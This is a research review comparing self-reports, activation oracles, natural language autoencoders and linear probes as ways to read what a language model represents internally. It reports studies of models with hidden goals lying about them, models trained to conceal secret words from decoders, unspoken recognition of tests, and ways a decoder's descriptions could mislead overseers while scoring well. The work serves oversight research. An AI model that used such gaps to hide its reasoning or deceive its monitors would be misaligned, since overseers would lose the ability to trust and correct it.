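By the data-processing inequality, a decoder's output D can't add information to its input h, because anyone who has h could run the decoder themselves. If a decoder's answers track some property, h must carry information about that property.

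But the target model may never have worked the property out. Suppose it reads a patient's note that mentions a fever, a stiff neck and a dislike of bright light, and h carries these three symptoms. A decoder with better medical knowledge could read them from h and answer "meningitis", even if the target model never made a diagnosis. The inequality still holds, because the symptoms carry information about the disease, but the decoder's answer attributes to the target model a diagnosis that only the decoder made.

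The inequality also rules out very little. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that in standard language models, two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. Billions of comparisons across six models found no two prompts with the same activation. In principle, that one activation therefore identifies the entire prompt and everything that follows from it. But the paper's algorithm for recovering a prompt needs the activations at every position, and the paper leaves open how to do it efficiently from the last one alone. The guarantee also doesn't cover models whose numbers have been deliberately rounded.

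Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that the activations of BERT, an earlier language model, for a sentence contain exactly as much information about the sentence's grammar as the sentence does. By this measure, a self-report that draws on the text and a decoder that draws on the activations start with the same information, and we could learn nothing about the target model by comparing them. Pimentel and colleagues suggested that researchers instead study how easily a reader can extract the information.

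### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made ease of extraction precise. They start from an intercepted message in code. The message has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would reveal them, but it is useless to a reader who can't break the code. Their measure therefore depends on a family V of predictors that the reader is able to use:

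I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | h)

H_V(Y | h) is the lowest average of −log(probability given to the correct answer) that any predictor in V can achieve when it receives h. H_V(Y) is the same quantity without h. If V contains every possible predictor, the difference H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | h) is ordinary mutual information.

Suppose Y is true whenever exactly one of two numbers in h is positive, and all four combinations of signs are equally common. A linear probe can do no better than guess, so it gets zero bits about Y from h. A small network with one hidden layer can learn the rule and get the full bit. An oracle might likewise succeed on the same activation where the probe fails, and neither result would be a mistake.

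Computation can increase usable information, as breaking a code does. This does not contradict the data-processing inequality because, as *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, the computation only makes existing information easier to use. A language model's layers do something similar when they turn text into activations from which a linear probe can read whether a statement is true. So if a very weak reader succeeds on h but not on the raw text, the target model probably did the computation that made the information usable. If the reader is as powerful as the target, its success is much weaker evidence of this.

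Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, use this measure to define when two representations contain the same information about a property. Neither may help the reader predict the property once the reader has the other. The definition carries over to the outputs of two methods, A and B:

I_V(A → Y | B) = 0 and I_V(B → Y | A) = 0

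Both conditions are necessary because one method may capture everything the other does and more. The result also depends on the property being compared. An oracle that names the animal and a probe that only detects animals may give the same information about whether the next line ends in an animal, but not about which animal it is. The result depends on the predictor used to read the outputs too, because a more capable predictor may extract the same information from two outputs when a simple one does not.

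### When the reader learns the task

A powerful reader may also score well because it learned the task from its training examples, rather than because of anything the target model computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They assigned each word a random part of speech, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition, and trained probes to predict these labels. A probe can only succeed at this by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

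On activations from ELMo, another early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the second did nearly as well on meaningless labels.

Pimentel and colleagues reject this reasoning. They argue that the most accurate probe always gives the best estimate of how much information an activation contains, and that selectivity penalises probes for being good at memorising. This is correct for mutual information, but someone who wants to know what the target model computed needs a probe that does little computation itself, and for that purpose low selectivity is a useful warning.

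Control tasks work poorly when the probe is itself a language model. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompted language model used as a probe scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, less than 20 points below its score on real ones. This made it look like the least selective probe, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. More recent work designs the control around a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a written chain of reasoning would lead to a correct answer when patched in elsewhere. Activations from earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. The control shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, and all 50 probes trained on the real labels in the main analysis beat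 it. For a decoder, the obvious shortcut is to infer the answer from the text, so the matching control is a text-only baseline, which is given the same text as the target model but none of its activations.

### Differences that can pass for differences in information

Even if researchers settle on a sense of sameness and a measure, the methods still differ in ways that can create or hide disagreement.

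A self-report involves a fresh computation over the whole conversation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) points out that asking a model in a separate interaction whether a prompt is a test therefore doesn't reveal whether it recognised the test the first time. In results the paper cites from the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests more often than Opus 4.5 when asked afterwards (45.5% against 12.5%), but mentioned them less often unprompted (2.3% against 11.0%).

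A decoder, by contrast, usually reads one layer at a few positions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their NLA to 50 random tokens from each response. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected evaluation awareness less often than the model stated it outright. The model's statement was a small part of a response thousands of tokens long, so the sample could easily miss it. But even the NLA's descriptions of tokens near the statement showed no awareness.

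Reading many tokens can also inflate a result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted a response as aware if any of the 50 descriptions indicated awareness. If each description had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, this rule would wrongly flag about 40% of responses. The real rate was evidently much lower, since they flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts. Even so, a single self-report is not directly comparable with 50 NLA descriptions.

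*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that an activation oracle receives only the direction of the target's activation, because the activation is rescaled. A probe can also use the activation's length. And since the oracle is an adapted copy of its target, the two may give the same answer from shared general knowledge, even if the activation contributed nothing.

The wording of a question can suggest its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings shifted their oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. An NLA avoids this problem, but its omissions are hard to score. If its description doesn't mention a test, the model may not have suspected one, or the verbalizer may have used its few paragraphs to describe something else.

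Training data can change what a decoder writes without much affecting how well it meets its objective. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* describes an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B in which Zhang and Turner varied only the descriptions used for the NLA's warm start. An NLA that started from implausible claims reached a reconstruction score (FVE) of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the standard version, but after training only 0.7% of its claims were plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard version. If two NLAs with the same target and almost the same score can differ this much, a disagreement between an NLA and an oracle may reflect their training data more than the activation.

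Finally, researchers have to convert free text into scores. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each description showed evaluation awareness, and found it difficult to separate references to a test from descriptions of a task's format. Their judge counted "Consistent with swebench task format" as aware, but not "Indian chemistry exam format". It matched two authors' grades on 97% of 186 descriptions, so it applied their criterion well, but this doesn't show that the criterion is right. Researchers also have to choose how to score single-word answers. Bersia and Gaintseva distinguish between an oracle that produces the exact secret word, one that produces a close associate, and one that only gives the word a high probability.

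### Whether to ask the model or read its activations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that asking the target model a follow-up question could detect unspoken evaluation awareness, but they prefer an NLA for two reasons. First, the verbalizer sees only a single activation, so they speculate that it is less able to draw new inferences than a model that can reread the whole conversation. Second, a follow-up question relies on the target model to answer honestly, whereas the verbalizer's training rewards it for encoding the activation comprehensively, regardless of what the target model would have said.

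The argument about inference is partly right. An activation from the middle of a response contains nothing from later text, and the verbalizer can't go back to look for cues. But it can still make inferences, as the decoder did from the patient's symptoms, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede elsewhere that it could infer things the activation doesn't encode. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, found that other decoders often answered from their own knowledge when they knew facts that the target did not.

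*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) questions the inference from a natural language autoencoder's (NLA's) description of a model's state to what the model believes. The NLA's descriptions indicate more awareness of being tested on tests than on ordinary traffic, and less when researchers make the tests more realistic. A state that only registered how artificial a prompt looks would produce the same pattern. The verbalizer, which puts the state into words, may be turning "this looks artificial" into "the model believes it is being tested".

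Šekrst and Geld compare this with work by the psychologists Ericsson and Simon, who separated reports of what a person attended to during a task from explanations that require further inference. A follow-up question can easily elicit such explanations. But a verbalizer also composes its account after the computation, so that account isn't clearly a report of the first kind. A linear probe is better for preventing extra inference, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say probes may meet both of their criteria. However, training a probe requires labels for what the model believed, which researchers lack.

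Direct evidence that activations can expose a dishonest answer comes from an oracle rather than an NLA. *Telling FIBS* (2026) asked models with hidden goals "Did you respond truthfully?" and filled in the answer "Yes." An activation oracle read the activations from this exchange without seeing the text. It separated false answers from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.80 to 1.00, depending on the model. The false answers all followed responses about the model's hidden goal and the honest ones followed responses about other matters, so the oracle may have detected the subject as well as the lie.

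Other evidence suggests that a decoder won't always reveal what its target hides. Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles named a secret word much less often when they started from a model trained to conceal it, and an NLA's two halves also start as copies of the target. Rewarding reconstruction is also not the same as rewarding honesty. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description that says a state responds to words like "sorry", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to rebuild the activation, so the second could be false without lowering the reconstruction score.

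A readout avoids one risk, that the target model chooses to lie when asked. We still have to check whether the answer is true, and the readout's advantage on inference is a matter of degree.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair test would use the same target model and prompts for every method, and the same activation for every method that reads one. It would ask each method the same question, in several wordings and with the answer options in both orders, about a property that none of them had been trained on. One judge would score all the free text without knowing which method wrote it. The researchers would report accuracy, error consistency and each method's agreement with itself, and measure how much each adds beyond the others and beyond a text-only baseline. To test the fourth sense of sameness, they would also alter the activation and see which answers changed.

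Self-reports are hard to fit into this design because researchers can't restrict a model's answer to what one activation contains. They can instead give the decoder activations from the follow-up exchange, as *Telling FIBS* did. This makes the two inputs more similar, but the comparison is then about what the model represents while answering rather than what it represented during the task. Standardising the question also limits what an NLA can reveal, because a yes-or-no answer can't include anything researchers didn't think to ask about.

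A fair comparison needs a correct answer for each prompt, which is the hardest part to get. Donnelly and colleagues tried to create one by training Qwen3.5-27B to write the symbol § whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in words. Ten linear probes, activation oracles and the Jacobian lens all failed to predict the symbol reliably from earlier activations. But the symbol is an imperfect label. With no special instructions, the trained model wrote it on 91% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on none of the harmful requests in HarmBench, although the original model had mentioned being tested in its responses to 14% of those requests. The symbol seems mainly to indicate whether the model recognised an exam question, which is only one way a model can notice a test.

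## Experiments that run several methods on the same task

In June 2026, Bai and six co-authors compared self-reports, an activation oracle and an NLA on the same prompts. They mainly studied Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model by current standards. They checked whether each method indicated that a prompt came from a test, and whether it predicted features of a story the model had not yet written. No method consistently did best, and the NLA mostly wrote about things the other two had not been asked about.

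### Recognising a test

The team took 200 prompts from each of three datasets: a benchmark for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the difficult reasoning problems in BIG-Bench Hard, and the harmful requests in StrongREJECT. For both the self-report and the oracle, the team used two multiple-choice questions about each prompt. The first was how likely the interaction was to be "an evaluation, benchmarking, or auditing setup", on a five-step scale, and the top two steps counted as awareness. The second was which description best fit the interaction, and either "benchmarking or evaluation setup" or "research experiment studying model behavior" counted as awareness. The NLA received no question. A language model judged whether the NLA's descriptions showed awareness, using a prompt adapted from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues.

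Self-reports showed the most awareness on all three datasets, while the oracle and the NLA each stayed below 5%. But in Anthropic's audits of Claude models, NLAs had mostly shown more awareness than the models stated. Bai's team suggest the results differ because those audits used larger models and compared the NLA with what the model wrote unprompted in its reasoning, which is a weaker baseline than its answer to a direct question.

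The ranking of the methods also changed with the target model. The team repeated the test with oracles that Karvonen and colleagues had released for two other models. The oracle showed more awareness than the self-report on Qwen 3 8B and less on Gemma 2 9B.

In one failure, the oracle described its own prompt rather than the target model's. When reasoning about whether an interaction was a test, it wrote, "The structured format and specific layer mention suggest a controlled environment". The target model's prompt mentioned no layer, but the oracle's prompt has the form "Layer 18: ? ? ?" followed by a question.

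Bai's team think the placeholders cause the failure. The standard method adds the target's activation to whatever the oracle has already computed at each question mark, so information about the oracle's own prompt remains there and can leak into the answer. Replacing the placeholder's activation might not fix this, because the prompt would still contain the text "Layer 18". The team saw the failure in an oracle they had trained on a narrow set of tasks, but not in the released oracles, which had more varied training. Questions about testing are also especially prone to this failure, because an oracle's prompt looks like part of an experiment.

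It is hard to say which method was right about awareness, because nobody knows which of the 600 prompts the model represented as tests. All 600 came from benchmarks, so a method that always answered "very likely" would have scored 100%. The questions put to the self-report and the oracle also contained a cue that the NLA did not get.

The oracle's score of under 5% is also far below chance. Two of the five options on each question counted as awareness, so picking at random would have given about 40%. The oracle strongly avoided those options, which could reflect an answering habit and be weak evidence of what it can read. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found such a habit in oracles based on Qwen models, which tend to answer "No" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy, the original oracle's yes-or-no answers were 50% accurate,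 no better than chance. But ranking the same cases by how strongly the oracle favoured "Yes" over "No" gave an AUROC of 0.83. The oracle in Bai's experiment may have had a similar hidden signal. Testing this would require a ranking score and a set of ordinary conversations to compare with the benchmarks.

### Predicting a story

The correct answers are more certain in the story task. The team gave the target model an instruction such as "Write me a story about a lighthouse keeper" and had it choose the most probable token at every step, so there was exactly one story to predict. GPT-5.4 mini then wrote questions about the story's length, its characters' names and details such as whether the lighthouse was old. The team balanced the answers across prompts so that always guessing the same answer would not score well.

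They tested both self-report and decoding from activations with and without training on such questions. To decode without training, they inserted the activations into an ordinary copy of the model.

- **Qwen 2.5 7B.** Training helped both methods slightly, and the trained oracle ended up close to the trained self-report.
- **Gemma 2 9B.** The trained self-report and a released oracle with extra training on stories were again close.
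- **Qwen 3 8B.** The trained self-report did best. The released oracle did less well without extra training on stories.

So access to activations brought no clear advantage over asking the model. Even the ordinary copy, which had never learned to read activations, did better than the team expected, and they ask how much of any oracle's success comes from the underlying model's general ability. Similarly, when Bauer and colleagues trained a model on an oracle's objective but gave it the preceding text instead of activations, it performed about as well as the oracle. They ran this only once, early in the project, and do not consider it strong evidence.

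An NLA can't take questions about the lighthouse story, so Bai's team collected its descriptions at every token of the story prompts and had a language model extract any predictions. After they removed predictions that only restated the prompt, 60.8% of the rest came true. The figure was about 62% for the last two tokens, where the model is about to start writing. That is respectable for a method trained only to help rebuild activations, but the experiment has no baseline for guessing. Many people would have predicted the storm and the ship in distress in the lighthouse story without any access to the model.

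The methods also had little to say about each other's questions. NLA descriptions contained no answer to more than 95% of the benchmark's questions. When the team turned the NLA's own predictions into questions, the other methods did worse than the NLA had:

| Method | Correct on points the NLA had predicted |
|---|---|
| NLA | 60.8% |
| Self-report, trained | 47.7% |
| Self-report, untrained | 44.3% |
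| Oracle, trained | 27.3% |
| Activations in an untrained copy | 20.1% |

This table favors the NLA, whose output in effect determined the topics. The NLA made a prediction only where its description included one, while the other methods had to answer every question.

Bai's team conclude that self-reports and oracles are more similar in the information they capture than either is to the NLA. Each method answered some questions correctly that the other missed, but training both on the stories increased the number they both got right. The evidence is fairly weak, because the count of shared correct answers rises whenever both methods become more accurate, and training two methods on the same labels may itself make their answers converge.

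### Three explanations for the disagreement

Bai's team did not test which of their three explanations for disagreement are correct. More than one could be true, but each leads to somewhat different predictions.

The methods may describe different parts of a single computation. If so, a decoder should improve as it receives more of that computation. Bauer and colleagues found this improvement when they asked an oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. With only the final token's activation, the oracle's answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness. With activations from about 20 tokens, it matched Qwen3-8B's own answers to the same question given the full text. With the last 50 tokens, it did better than Qwen3-8B, averaging 2.10. Unsupported details also became less frequent, roughly in proportion to the number of activations supplied.

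The methods might instead reflect different mechanisms that produce the same behaviour. Earlier work found that language models do arithmetic by combining many narrow rules of thumb rather than using a single procedure. Two decoders trained differently could each detect a different rule, and both could be correct. To check this, researchers would have to disable one mechanism at a time and see which method's answers changed.

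The pessimistic explanation is that some of the text has little basis in the computation. A model trained or prompted to explain itself will produce an explanation even when there is nothing stable to explain. The oracle that cited its own layer number is a clear example. Bai's team raise the milder worry that a method may predict well on one task by learning many local associations between prompts and answers, without any general model of how the target behaves. The released oracle's weak results on stories are consistent with this, but could also reflect a lack of training on the format.

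### Two descriptions of one activation

Differences in input can't explain a disagreement between two decoders that read the same activation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, October 2026) compares a released NLA with a released oracle on Gemma-3-12B, using 93 real conversations between users and chatbots as prompts. Both decoders read the activation at layer 32 of 48, two tokens before the end of the conversation. The oracle was prompted with "Describe this text."

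A language model split each description into short concepts, then graded whether the other method's description supported each one. The NLA's text did not support 71% of the oracle's concepts, and the oracle's text did not support 84% of the NLA's. The difference between these rates is partly due to length, since the oracle's answers averaged 4.1 concepts and the NLA's averaged 12.4. In the first conversations that Denamganaï inspected, the oracle described the topic of the conversation, while the NLA described the format and plan of the reply.

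Descriptions of any two chatbot conversations would overlap somewhat, so Denamganaï also graded each description against the other decoder's text for an unrelated conversation. Using the text for the same conversation closed 25% of the gap between this baseline and full support for the oracle's concepts, and 14% for the NLA's. The two decoders therefore shared some information about the particular conversation, but not much.

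The low overlap between the oracle's and the NLA's descriptions doesn't mean they contradict each other, because a concept missing from one description can still be true. When the same oracle read the same token at layers 24 and 32, its two descriptions also overlapped by only 18% to 19% on this scale, so changing the layer alone can change a description about as much as changing the decoder. The study does not measure how much two descriptions of the same activation by the same decoder would overlap, so it is unclear what figure would count as full agreement.

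The oracle was also tested on a question ("Describe this text.") and a layer (32) that were not in its training, which covered layers 12, 24 and 36. Its answers might match the NLA's output more closely if it were asked about the points in that output.

### Telling a true account from a near miss

An overseer reading two different descriptions needs to know whether either would help them reject a false claim. Denamganaï tested this with a game from research on how artificial agents learn to communicate, in which one player describes something and a second player has to pick it out from a set of candidates. NLA training has no candidates, so it never requires a description to rule anything out.

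The candidates in this game were short accounts of a conversation. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct read each transcript and wrote a true account of one aspect of it, such as its topic or what the user did. It then wrote up to eight false versions by changing one or two claims, for instance turning "reality-shifting" into "time-traveling". Another language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, received a decoder's text and the shuffled accounts, and had to pick the account the text supported. In an easier version, the wrong answers were true accounts of other conversations.

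The score is the share of wrong accounts that rank below the true one, so 0.5 is chance. The edited accounts may look alike in ways that give the true one away, so Denamganaï reran the game with a decoder's text about a different conversation, and treated the result as a floor:

gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

With the text of Qwen2.5-7B's NLA, the score was 0.615 and the floor 0.563, so the gain was 0.052 / 0.437, or 12%.

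| Text given to the judge | Gain at picking the right conversation | Gain at picking the true account over edited ones |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 95% | 100% |
| NLA, Gemma-3-12B | 77% | 26% |
| NLA, Qwen2.5-7B | 73% | 12% |
| Oracle, Gemma-3-12B, layer 32 | 60% | 19% |
| Oracle, Gemma-3-12B, layer 24 | 47% | 8% |
| Logit lens, Gemma-3-12B | 21% | 7% |
| Logit lens, Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 2% |

The NLA and the oracle both convey the gist of a conversation and lose most of the detail that separates a true account from a slightly false one. At layer 32, the difference between them on the harder game is small compared with the uncertainty, with 95% intervals of 18% to 34% for the NLA and 11% to 26% for the oracle. The transcript's result is near-perfect partly because a judge that had read the transcript had already removed any false account it found convincing.

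Some of the loss may occur before a decoder writes anything. Denamganaï fitted a linear probe to predict a numerical summary of the transcript's meaning from Qwen's activation. Ranking the accounts by their similarity to this prediction gave gains of 74% on the easy game and 17% on the hard one, similar to the NLA's. When the true account was reworded, the probe's gain on the hard game fell to 5%, indistinguishable from zero, while the judge reading the NLA's text kept a gain of 12%. So the NLA's text contained a little information about the claims themselves, whereas the probe's success may have depended on wording.

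Training an NLA to reconstruct activations more accurately would not guarantee an improvement. Suppose that the verbalizer AV swaps the words "trademark" and "copyright" throughout its descriptions, and that the reconstructor AR swaps them back before it rebuilds the activation. If σ stands for the swap, then

(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV

The reconstructions and the score are exactly the same, but the descriptions would now mislead a reader. The proof covers any consistent recoding of the text and shows that a high reconstruction score does not guarantee a readable description, though the two may still tend to occur together in practice.

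Real NLAs do not seem to fail for this reason. Denamganaï used reconstructors to compare each account with the NLA's description, trying both the NLA's own reconstructor and the one from the other model's NLA. On Qwen's descriptions, the two did equally well. On Gemma's, the gain from using the NLA's own reconstructor was 12 points higher when the true account kept its original wording, so Gemma's NLA does appear to have some private conventions. But both NLAs did poorly on the hard game, including Qwen's, whose own reconstructor had no advantage.

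### Five decoders under one protocol

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, reran five earlier decoders on the same texts. Three require training (LatentQA, activation oracles and the Universal Activation Verbalizer, or UAV) and two do not (Patchscopes and SelfIE). UAV passes activations through a small trained adapter so that one model can decode another's activations. The comparison did not include NLAs.

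Each text had at most 64 tokens and came from one of six sources, including Wikipedia, news, scientific papers and messages to chatbots. The decoder received the activation at the last token and answered one question about the gist and one about a detail. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, scored the answers against the text. These are the average scores on 1,560 test texts, where 1 is perfect:

| Decoder | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-Small-24B |
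|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 0.027 | 0.017 |
| SelfIE | 0.120 | 0.044 |
| Activation oracle | 0.423 | 0.496 |
| LatentQA | 0.475 | 0.516 |
| UAV | 0.492 | 0.433 |

Training the decoder makes the largest difference by far. An investigator who used only Patchscopes here would conclude that the activation held almost no information about the text, but the trained decoders recovered more. The differences among the trained decoders are smaller and less consistent. UAV came first on Llama and last of the three on Mistral, where it used a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to write its answers. Zhao and colleagues let each method use its best layer, so the decoders did not always read the same activation. But the oracle and LatentQA both did best at layer 27 of Llama, so layer choice does not explain the gap between them.

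In the paper's own method, a decoder tries to write out the original text from the activation without seeing any question, and a separate model then answers questions from what the decoder wrote. At first this scored 0.458 on Llama, below LatentQA and UAV. Zhao and colleagues then sampled eight attempts at each text and trained the decoder to favor those from which a model could answer the questions, with a bonus for correct names and numbers. After four rounds, the score was 0.608. Qwen3-32B supplied both the training rewards and the test scores, so some of this gain may reflect biases in that model's scoring. The text also became repetitive. In 28% of outputs, at least half of the four-word sequences were repeated.

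A smaller test on 250 one-sentence patient summaries shows how each decoder's training affects its answers. None of the decoders recovered names reliably. UAV, LatentQA and the oracle gave the right name for 1% to 9% of patients and invented one for 87% to 99%. The new method was right for 3% but invented a name for only 10%. It did worse than UAV and the oracle at identifying a patient's sex. It was right 70% of the time, no better than a model with no information about the patient, while UAV was right every time and the oracle 99% of the time. The new method read the same layer as UAV, layer 31, so the information was available to it. It had scored 96% before its preference training, which seldom rewarded such details.

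Decoders that had to answer questions gave answers even when they couldn't find them, and a decoder that had to reconstruct text left out facts that didn't affect its reward. Either behavior could be mistaken for a difference in what the activation contains. The comparison also measures only how well decoders recover the text that the target model had read, so a decoder could do well without revealing anything about how the model interpreted that text.

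Even two decoders of the same type can differ considerably. Bauer and colleagues changed the standard training recipe for oracles on Qwen3-8B and measured the effect on AObench, their set of 11 tests. On a scale where 0 is chance, the score rose from 0.244 to 0.435. Replacing the LatentQA questions gave the largest single gain, bringing the score to 0.310. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the new questions by splitting a passage of the target's written reasoning in two and asking about the second part. The questions were meant to be hard to answer from the first part's text but possibly answerable from the target's activations on it. Reading five neighbouring layers at once also helped, as did training on the target's own writing instead of web pages.

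NLAs can also be used to develop oracles. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned an NLA on LatentQA's questions to hold a conversation about an activation. Bauer and colleagues expect reconstruction to become a better first stage for training oracles than predicting nearby tokens, because it ties the text to the activation from the start. They also suggest taking an oracle's training questions from topics that recur across many NLA descriptions of the same activation. Oracles trained this way would presumably agree with NLAs more often, but that agreement would be poor evidence that either was right.

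### What a probe finds and a decoder leaves out

A linear probe is a useful check on a decoder because it can show that a property was easy to recover. Bauer and colleagues trained oracles on narrow tasks about a model's reasoning and compared them with probes. The oracles consistently matched the probes but never did significantly better. They report this as a general observation, without scores, and advise anyone who builds an oracle to aim to match probes. If this result holds widely, an oracle adds little when an investigator already has a specific property in mind and enough labelled examples, but would be useful when either is missing.

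Oracles without such practice can do worse than probes. AObench was partly a response to earlier safety tests, which used an oracle for Qwen3-32B to detect answers that had changed to suit the user. Given the model's whole response, the oracle had an AUROC of 0.60, while a probe on the same activations had 0.77. The comparison favours the probe, because it was scored on the examples used to fit it, and the oracle's test set had only 20 prompts. A tendency to answer "No" can't explain the oracle's result, though, since AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold between "Yes" and "No".

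Another of those tests used 54 short passages that each appeared word for word after both a complete problem and one missing a necessary fact. The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of the 54 pairs. Bauer and colleagues included a similar test in AObench, with identical tokens from different contexts, and their new recipe substantially improved the results on it.

Denamganaï found a clearer gap between probes and decoders. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a Stanford professor's opinion that the answer was D. If a model answered B without the hint and D with it, the hint had caused the answer. In the control prompts, the hint pointed to the answer the model had chosen without it. The two kinds of prompt look alike, so you can tell them apart only by checking the model's answer without the hint.

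Just before the model wrote its answer, a linear probe could tell the two cases apart with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.73 for Qwen and 0.76 to 0.87 for Gemma, depending on the set of questions. Yet none of the NLAs' descriptions at that point (465 for Qwen and 630 for Gemma) mentioned a hint. Reading text from the NLAs, the oracle or the logit lens improved a judge's assessments of whether the hint had mattered by at most 8%.

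The probe had the advantage of learning from labelled examples, and on Qwen, Denamganaï chose the token, out of nine, where it worked best. The probe could also have used a shortcut, because the misleading hints always pointed to wrong options. When Denamganaï removed this shortcut by keeping only questions that Qwen had got wrong anyway, the probe still reached 0.84, but on just 14 questions. At the end of the hint, Qwen's NLA did describe the hint's content, but it did so whether or not the hint changed the answer.

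An NLA may omit the hint simply because it used its few paragraphs for something else. This can't explain the blind spots that Bersia and Gaintseva found in oracles trained on models with a secret word, because they asked for the word directly. Training on any model with a secret might make an oracle worse in general, so they also tested each oracle on models hiding the other words (the five were leaf, moon, wave, flag and book):

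| Oracle trained on activations from | Names the exact word | Names the word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

These figures are for models that had learned to give clues without saying the word. For models that refused to discuss their secret, all the oracles did worse and the gaps were smaller. When one model hid both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on either word tended to miss that word and find the other.

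Probes could still find the word inside these oracles, so the information seems to be lost before it reaches the answer. Removing the weight changes from the oracle's training in layers 18 to 23 did the most to restore the word to its answers. Bersia and Gaintseva did not identify the exact mechanism. One plausible explanation is that the oracle learned not to use traces of the word because they were present throughout training but never helped with any of the questions.

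Repeating the question would probably not expose a blind spot of this kind. Bauer and colleagues recommend asking an oracle the same question ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight of the ten agree. On a similar secret-word task, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but left only 19.4% of the items answered. This works when an oracle's mistakes vary between attempts, but Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles were often confident in the wrong word.

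## Self-reports compared with probes of the same state

Asking a model about its state can change that state. Researchers can check for this with a linear probe, which can measure the same property before the question, after it, and in a copy of the conversation without the question. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) did this for four mood-like states in eight open models. The models' ratings of their own states were only weakly related to the probe scores before the question, and somewhat more strongly related to the scores after it.

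### Rating a mood during a conversation

The states were wellbeing (sad to happy), interest (bored to interested), focus (distracted to focused) and impulsivity (planning to impulsive). These are names for directions in the activations, and Martorell and Bianchi take no position on whether models have experiences. The models came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and had between 1 and 27 billion parameters. Each model held 100 ten-turn conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played the user, for a total of 800 conversations and 8,000 replies. Some conversations were about everyday tasks, and others were about situations meant to provoke one of the states.

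They built each probe from the difference in average activations between replies the model wrote when told to act, for example, happy and replies it wrote when told to act sad. After every reply in the main conversations, they asked the model to rate how happy it was "right now, from 0 to 9", and asked about the other three states separately. They then discarded each question and answer so that no rating could influence a later one. The rating was an average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. If the model gave 6 and 7 a probability of 50% each, the rating would be 6.5.

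They compared this rating with the probe's score at several points, of which three matter most:

- **Before the question.** The average score over the reply that the model had just written.
- **After the question.** The score at the token where the model starts to answer the rating question.
- **Without the question.** The score at the start of the model's next reply in the original conversation, where the user's real message takes the place of the rating question.

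| Probe reading | Change in rating per standard deviation of probe score (averages for the four states) | Positive, significant links (of 32) | Rating variance explained in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the question | 0.02 to 0.11 SD | 13 | 2.0% |
| After the question | 0.09 to 0.33 SD | 19 | 13.6% |
| Without the question | −0.02 to 0.04 SD | not given | not given |

The 32 cases are the four states in each of the eight models. The last column covers only the cases with a clear positive link, so the figures for all 32 would be lower. From the first turn of the conversation to the tenth, the models rated themselves happier, more interested and more focused, while the probe scores for all three states fell.

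A bad probe could produce the same results, so Martorell and Bianchi tested the probes without using the ratings. They steered the models in opposite directions along each probe, and another language model judged which of the two replies better expressed the state. It chose the expected reply 63% to 97% of the time, with a median of 82%. They also told the models to reply in, for example, the happiest way possible, then removed that instruction and scored the replies with the probes. The scores moved in the expected direction in all 32 cases, and significantly in 31.

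These tests show that the probes detect the mood a reply expresses. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that this may differ from an internal state independent of the text. They argue that a self-report that doesn't even follow the mood of the model's last reply is a poor measure of that mood. This is fair, though the rating could still follow something that none of the four probes detects.

Asking the question also changed the probe scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with readings taken without it. A question about the length of the last reply, which doesn't mention feelings, shifted the scores by the same amount.

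### How a rating can depend on a state and still mismeasure it

Steering experiments suggest that the models do use these directions when they choose a rating. Moving the activations along the probe for a state changed that state's rating in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 cases, by an average of 0.9 to 2.1 points depending on the state. But a control experiment weakens this evidence. In the two smallest Llama models, Martorell and Bianchi also steered by the same amount along 20 random directions. Steering along the probe had a larger effect than all 20 in only four of eight cases.

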